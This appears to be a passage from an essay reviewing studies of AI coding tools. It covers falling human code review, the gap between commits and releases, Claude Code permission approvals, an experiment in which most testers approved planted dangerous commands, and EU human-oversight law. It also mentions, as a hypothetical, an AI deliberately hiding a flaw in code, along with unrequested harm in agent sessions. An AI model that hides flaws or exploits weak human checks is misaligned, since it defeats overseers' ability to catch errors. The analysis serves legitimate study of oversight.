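In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The conditions were unusually favourable because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

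The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and grew further the more they used it. The main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

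The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less detailed, and the share of pull requests with written comments from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

These percentages hide how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 at the end:

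| What people did | Before, out of 100 | At the end, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. To keep commenting on the same share, reviewers would have needed to cover 121 pull requests, nearly twice as many as they did. Careful review did not count towards the target, and late in the period the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

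AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rush, 114 hours at its peak and still 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through careful review.

It is hard to tell whether the missing reviews did any harm. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. Reverts also miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites much worse results from the software analytics company Faros AI, which found that incidents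 per pull request more than tripled and merges without any review rose by 31 percent, but warns that Faros sells products in this market.

The study covers one company, and the pressure came from an executive's target, so it does not measure the effect of competition between companies. The company was also far from losing control, since managers could have hired reviewers, slowed the work or undone changes at any time. Nobody tested whether the staff could still maintain the code without AI, which would be a better measure of how dependent the company had become. If an AI had deliberately hidden a flaw in the code, the revert figures would probably look the same.

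### More code than releases

Requiring a person to read every change limits how quickly a company can use AI-written code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for such limits in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer one year earlier.

The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. Together they raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, while releases, the versions packaged for users, rose by only 30 percent.

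Their explanation is that people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it, and that more code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so far below 1 that code and human effort have to be combined in roughly fixed proportions. If people's effort at each later stage stays the same, their model gives:

1 ÷ (gain at the next stage)³ = 0.75 ÷ (gain at this stage)³ + 0.25

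Here a gain of 2 means twice as much output. If AI made code unlimited, the first term on the right would vanish, and output at the next stage could rise by a factor of only 1.59. Releases are five stages beyond lines of code, and applying the formula five times leaves a gain of about 9 percent. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by about 10 percent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang chose the model's numbers to fit the autocomplete data, so this match is weaker evidence for the model than an independent prediction would be.

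If the model is roughly right, human steps were still slowing software development considerably. But the model also implies that a company gains most by automating the later steps, because fewer bottlenecks come after them. A slow human check therefore holds back development, but is also the most attractive step to automate next. The company in He's study reached that point within months.

The gap between 180 and 30 percent could have other causes:

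- The two figures do not cover the same tools. The 180 percent includes autonomous agents, whose effect on releases the study could not measure. Without them, commits rose by about 140 percent.
- Cheap code may encourage experiments that nobody ever meant to release.
- Releases lag behind code. The effect on them built up gradually, and the estimates stop 30 weeks after adoption.
- There may be too few users. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

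A shortage of users would limit the benefits of faster programming even if AI did all the reviewing. It would not slow a company that writes software for its own AI research, since the company uses that software itself. The data also leave out most internal company software, which is the kind used in that research.

The two studies disagree about why the gains grew. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on early adopters rose sharply after a better model came out, which suggests that the model caused the increase. The study by He found no extra gain for AI users after any new model, though by then it had few non-users left for comparison. If output does jump with every new model, reviewers in a rapid takeoff could face several surges before they had adapted to the first.

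Neither study provides much evidence about other industries. Programmers can run automatic tests in minutes and undo most mistakes, so they can risk dropping a check to see what happens. Mistakes in a hospital are harder to reverse, so a hospital might keep its human checks longer, or suffer more if it dropped them. Other industries also offer little to measure yet. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, describes an Anthropic study of how people use agents.

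### Trust and inattention

People also make decisions while an agent is working. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, such as one that deletes a file, or the user can let it proceed without asking. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 percent of its steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. It is plausible that their trust was justified, though people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been the most likely to keep using it.

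Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because an attentive user would approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they were willing to disagree when they had one substantial question to consider.

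Determining whether people approve commands out of trust or inattention requires showing them commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

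Anthropic's automated check, which uses a classifier to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It missed 116, and people caught only 6 of those. In this experiment, asking people to approve everything the classifier had allowed would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm anything they cared about, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, possibly for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

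Even with these weaknesses, the experiment is good evidence that frequent, repetitive approvals are a poor safeguard. In August, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. For routine commands, this looks like a sensible replacement for human decisions rather than a reckless one forced by competition. Business customers who used the check also merged or submitted about 25 percent more pull requests. Safety and economic pressure both favored the change, so this case doesn't show which would prevail if they conflicted.

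Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This works only if users notice which requests are high-stakes after the agent has spent hours on work that didn't need their attention.

### Laws that require a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit and policing, but not ordinary programming. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. When a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

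None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If AI research is automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, organisations will have settled into using much more capable systems before the duty begins.

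Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious, such as a refusal of credit. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but people usually still have a right to have a person step in. Because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, companies have a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a German credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily.

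Required review becomes a formality when the reviewer would make the same decision in every case. This can happen because reviewers have too little time or information, or because they would get into trouble for refusing. Paperwork will not reveal that a review has become a formality. In Anthropic's experiment, a log would have shown that a person had considered every command, including the dangerous ones that more than 86 percent of the testers approved.

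*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. It is far easier for inspectors to confirm that a stop button exists than to confirm that someone would press it in time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the act makes the developer responsible for making reviewers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A developer can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many cases they review each day.

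Regulators could instead require employers to test their reviewers with known errors, as the insurer in the earlier example could. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is practical for coding agents. Employers would have reason to give each reviewer fewer cases if the catch rate fell over the working day. A rate that stayed low would suggest moving people to decisions they handle better, such as approving the plan before the agent starts.
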